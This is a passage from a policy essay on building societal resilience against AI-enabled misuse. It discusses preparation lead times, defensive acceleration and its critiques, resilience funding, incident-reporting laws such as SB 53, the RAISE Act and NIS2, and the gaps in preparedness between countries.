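Doubling the buffer to a year would still leave too little time for any of the measures in the last three rows. Access limits that add a few months therefore help mostly with software. The slower measures will be ready in time only if someone begins them long before the danger is obvious.

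Several of these times are optimistic. The American screening rule was only a condition of federal research funding, and a law that bound every DNA supplier might take longer. The rule was also fragile, and in May 2025 a new president ordered officials to revise or replace it. The 18 months for respirators was a plan made at the start of a pandemic, when hospitals everywhere wanted them. The median time for patches doesn't reflect the slowest cases, and Hacktron notes that some systems stay vulnerable for months or years.

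The figure for old computers measures such a tail. Microsoft ended general support for Windows XP in April 2014, and about 2,300 computers in Britain's National Health Service still ran it more than five years later. That was only around 0.2% of the service's computers, so most of the upgrading went faster than the table suggests, but an intruder may need only one outdated computer.

Nobody can make a vaccine for an unknown pathogen, but governments can still build factories, arrange trials and fund treatments that work against many viruses. Toner suggests using the buffer for all of this. A factory that is ready when the outbreak begins saves months early in the response, when delay matters most.

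Governments can also do some of the slow work in advance, through laws and contracts, without being certain that the danger will come. A legislature can enact a screening law that takes effect when a model passes a certain test, so the debate is over before the emergency. A government can sign a contract that pays a manufacturer to keep a production line ready.

Many of the slow measures, like cleaner indoor air, are worth having even without an AI-assisted attack. Replacing old hospital computers reduces breakdowns and helps against ordinary criminals, and stockpiled respirators are useful in a bad flu season. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argued in February that there was a narrow window for deliberate preparation while threats from open-weight models were still comparatively limited. That window has since narrowed for software, but it may still be fairly wide for pandemics if the laboratory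 evidence is a good guide.

### Defensive acceleration

If preparation takes so long, one response is to develop protective technologies faster. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to deliberately favor technologies that protect, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, instead of slowing down or speeding up all technology. This approach is usually called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin prefers defenses that work without a powerful central authority, so d/acc is partly an alternative to mass surveillance.

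The Course Correct, a blog about catastrophic risks, gives a good summary of the case for resilience before criticizing it. Nobody can make a technology safe by trial and error if its first failure might be a catastrophe. Regulating every machine that makes DNA is hard, but it matters less that some escape regulation if everyone can quickly get vaccines and treatments. Bernardi and colleagues also want governments to encourage defensive AI.

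The blog objects that the balance between attack and defense depends on each conflict's geography, aims and weapons, and is not fixed by the technology. The same wall or vaccine can therefore make one conflict safer and another more dangerous.

In the blog's invented example, a country fortifies its borders against two neighbors. The walls deter the first neighbor's army. The second neighbor has long kept contagious biological weapons but never used them, because an outbreak would have spread back to its own people. It no longer has that fear, because the walls would contain the outbreak. The author compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending, and multiplies the ratios for the two directions in which an attack could go. The conflict with the first neighbor moves from 1:2, which favors attack, to 3:1, which favors defense. The conflict with the second ends up at 1:50. The geometric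 mean of the two is about 1:4, so by this measure the region now favors attack. The author acknowledges that nobody knows the right way to combine such numbers.

Missile defense is a real example of the same problem. A country that can shoot down most of an enemy's missiles may feel freer to strike first, so the enemy may build more missiles or strike earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit such defenses, partly for this reason.

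This objection is strong when the attackers are governments but weak when they are criminals or lone terrorists. The blog accepts that society can always count as the defender against a lone attacker. A power company can patch its computers without starting an arms race with ransomware gangs. Even between governments, the danger comes mainly from protection that only one side has. A country that reserves a vaccine for its own soldiers could appear to be preparing an attack, and sharing the vaccine with its rivals would avoid that impression.

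Another objection is that some defensive tools, such as software for finding flaws, are also weapons, including for criminals. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI which helps a government understand its country can also help it watch its citizens. Air filters and backup generators don't have this problem. A sensible version of d/acc would therefore spend public money on physical protection and faster repair before spending it on better ways of finding flaws, which companies are already buying.

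The Course Correct criticizes enthusiasts of defensive technology for relying on invention alone and neglecting alliances, investigations and competent public agencies, though it doesn't reject the technology itself. The delays in the table support this criticism, since respirators, patches and newer computers all existed already.

### What governments and companies have paid for

Experts increasingly treat resilience as its own subject. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added it as a fourth area of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. They also thought that government preparations for AI-enabled terrorism might be especially important in the coming months.

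Spending on resilience started small. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by early 2026 AISI had offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes an AISI program that aims to find out where protection is most urgent by studying how people use AI in practice. Microsoft and OpenAI created a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers.

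Project Glasswing came with $100 million in free use of Anthropic's model and $4 million in cash donations, according to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. That provides far more for finding flaws than for paying people to fix them, although Anthropic has since added a $35 million fund for open-source software.

OpenAI's Stargate project has pledges of $500 billion for AI infrastructure over four years, or about $14 million an hour. All of the British grants together would pay for a little over 20 minutes of it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most spending that protects people from misuse, such as a hospital's new computers or a city's sewage monitoring, isn't counted as spending on AI resilience.

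### Incident-reporting laws

Lawmakers have moved faster on incident reporting than on money. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a voluntary EU code under which they track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

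Even a 72-hour reporting deadline is too long to stop an attack in progress. The best model in AISI's test typically needed about 15 hours, so an attacker with the same model could finish two days before the report was due. The reports help protect the next victim and support the first step of the adaptation cycle, which is knowing what is happening. The Singapore Consensus compares shared reporting to competing aircraft makers pooling accident data.

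Developers usually can't report misuse of a downloaded model, but victims can report some of it. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, power companies and other important organizations to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant cyber incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty applies whichever model the attacker used. The victim may not know that AI was involved, but it can describe the attack well enough for others to protect themselves.

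### How prepared people think they are

The share of respondents with little confidence in their country's ability to respond to major cyber incidents rose to 31% in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. It was 26% a year earlier, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. Among public bodies, 23% called their own cyber resilience inadequate, compared with 11% of private companies. That is worrying because public bodies run many of the services that an attack on infrastructure would disrupt.

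IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of American national security professionals from the spring and summer of 2026, in which 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the country. Such surveys measure opinion, and a country's confidence could fall because its experts have started to examine the problem. We would learn more from drills, which can measure how long a utility takes to recover.

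### Too many institutions, too little money

Resilience requires many people to act in the same few years. In the power company's case, the police have to cooperate with foreign police, the company has to patch its systems, the hospital has to test its generators, and the city has to plan for days without electricity. A failure in one place can undo success in another. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work.

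Toner argues that having so many people who can help is an advantage, because progress doesn't depend on one treaty or one government, and a town or a start-up can begin without permission. This is right about measures that work separately. For example, a hospital with a good generator is safer whatever the power company does. The argument is less convincing for measures that need a national decision, such as a screening law, or a standard that every supplier has to follow.

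Incentives are part of the funding problem. A power company pays for better security, but the city bears most of the harm from a blackout, so the company will tend to spend too little. AI developers are in a similar position. In an MIT study described in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, experts gave developers, regulators and standards bodies the main responsibility for reducing AI risks, but thought the general public was most likely to suffer the consequences. Governments can improve these incentives with liability rules, insurance requirements, tax credits, or a promise to buy a protective product if somebody develops it.

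Climate policy shows that adaptation need not stay a minor concern. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation rather than cutting emissions. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI.

Funding also takes time to produce skilled defenders. In October 2026, after a run of serious vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October", the Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders, the specialists who handle break-ins, were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to patch the internet. That may be right, but a country can't train a thousand incident responders during a six-month buffer, and when the existing ones are busy, the customers who pay least will probably wait longest.

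### Countries without frontier developers

Attackers everywhere can get published weights at once, but defenses spread much less evenly. The developer chooses who gets early access, and its own government may restrict that choice, as the American licensing order of June 2026 did. A country with no frontier developer and few security engineers may therefore face the threat before it gets help. In the World Economic Forum's survey, confidence in national preparedness was highest in the Middle East and North Africa and lowest in Latin America and the Caribbean, so the divide doesn't simply follow wealth.

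Some protection does spread easily between countries. A browser update reaches a user in Peru about as quickly as one in California, and an open-weight model gives a Peruvian security team a tool that no foreign government can switch off. Once one country has written a good standard for screening DNA orders, others can copy the text. Countries with fewer services online also offer hackers fewer targets, at least for now.

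Generators, laboratories and trained nurses don't spread that way. In the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries reserved most of the early vaccine doses. Building up a health service or a competent cybersecurity agency takes many years, even with enough money. Rich countries have a selfish reason to help with disease surveillance, because an outbreak that starts in a place without laboratories will be larger when it reaches them. They have less reason to help a foreign water utility that has been hacked.

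Developers could take these differences into account before they release a model. Risk assessments now rely mostly on tests of the model itself. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes also assessing the resources, policies and other characteristics of the communities exposed to it. An open-weight release exposes communities in every country with internet access, so a developer that checks only whether American banks and hospitals are ready has not shown that the release is safe elsewhere.
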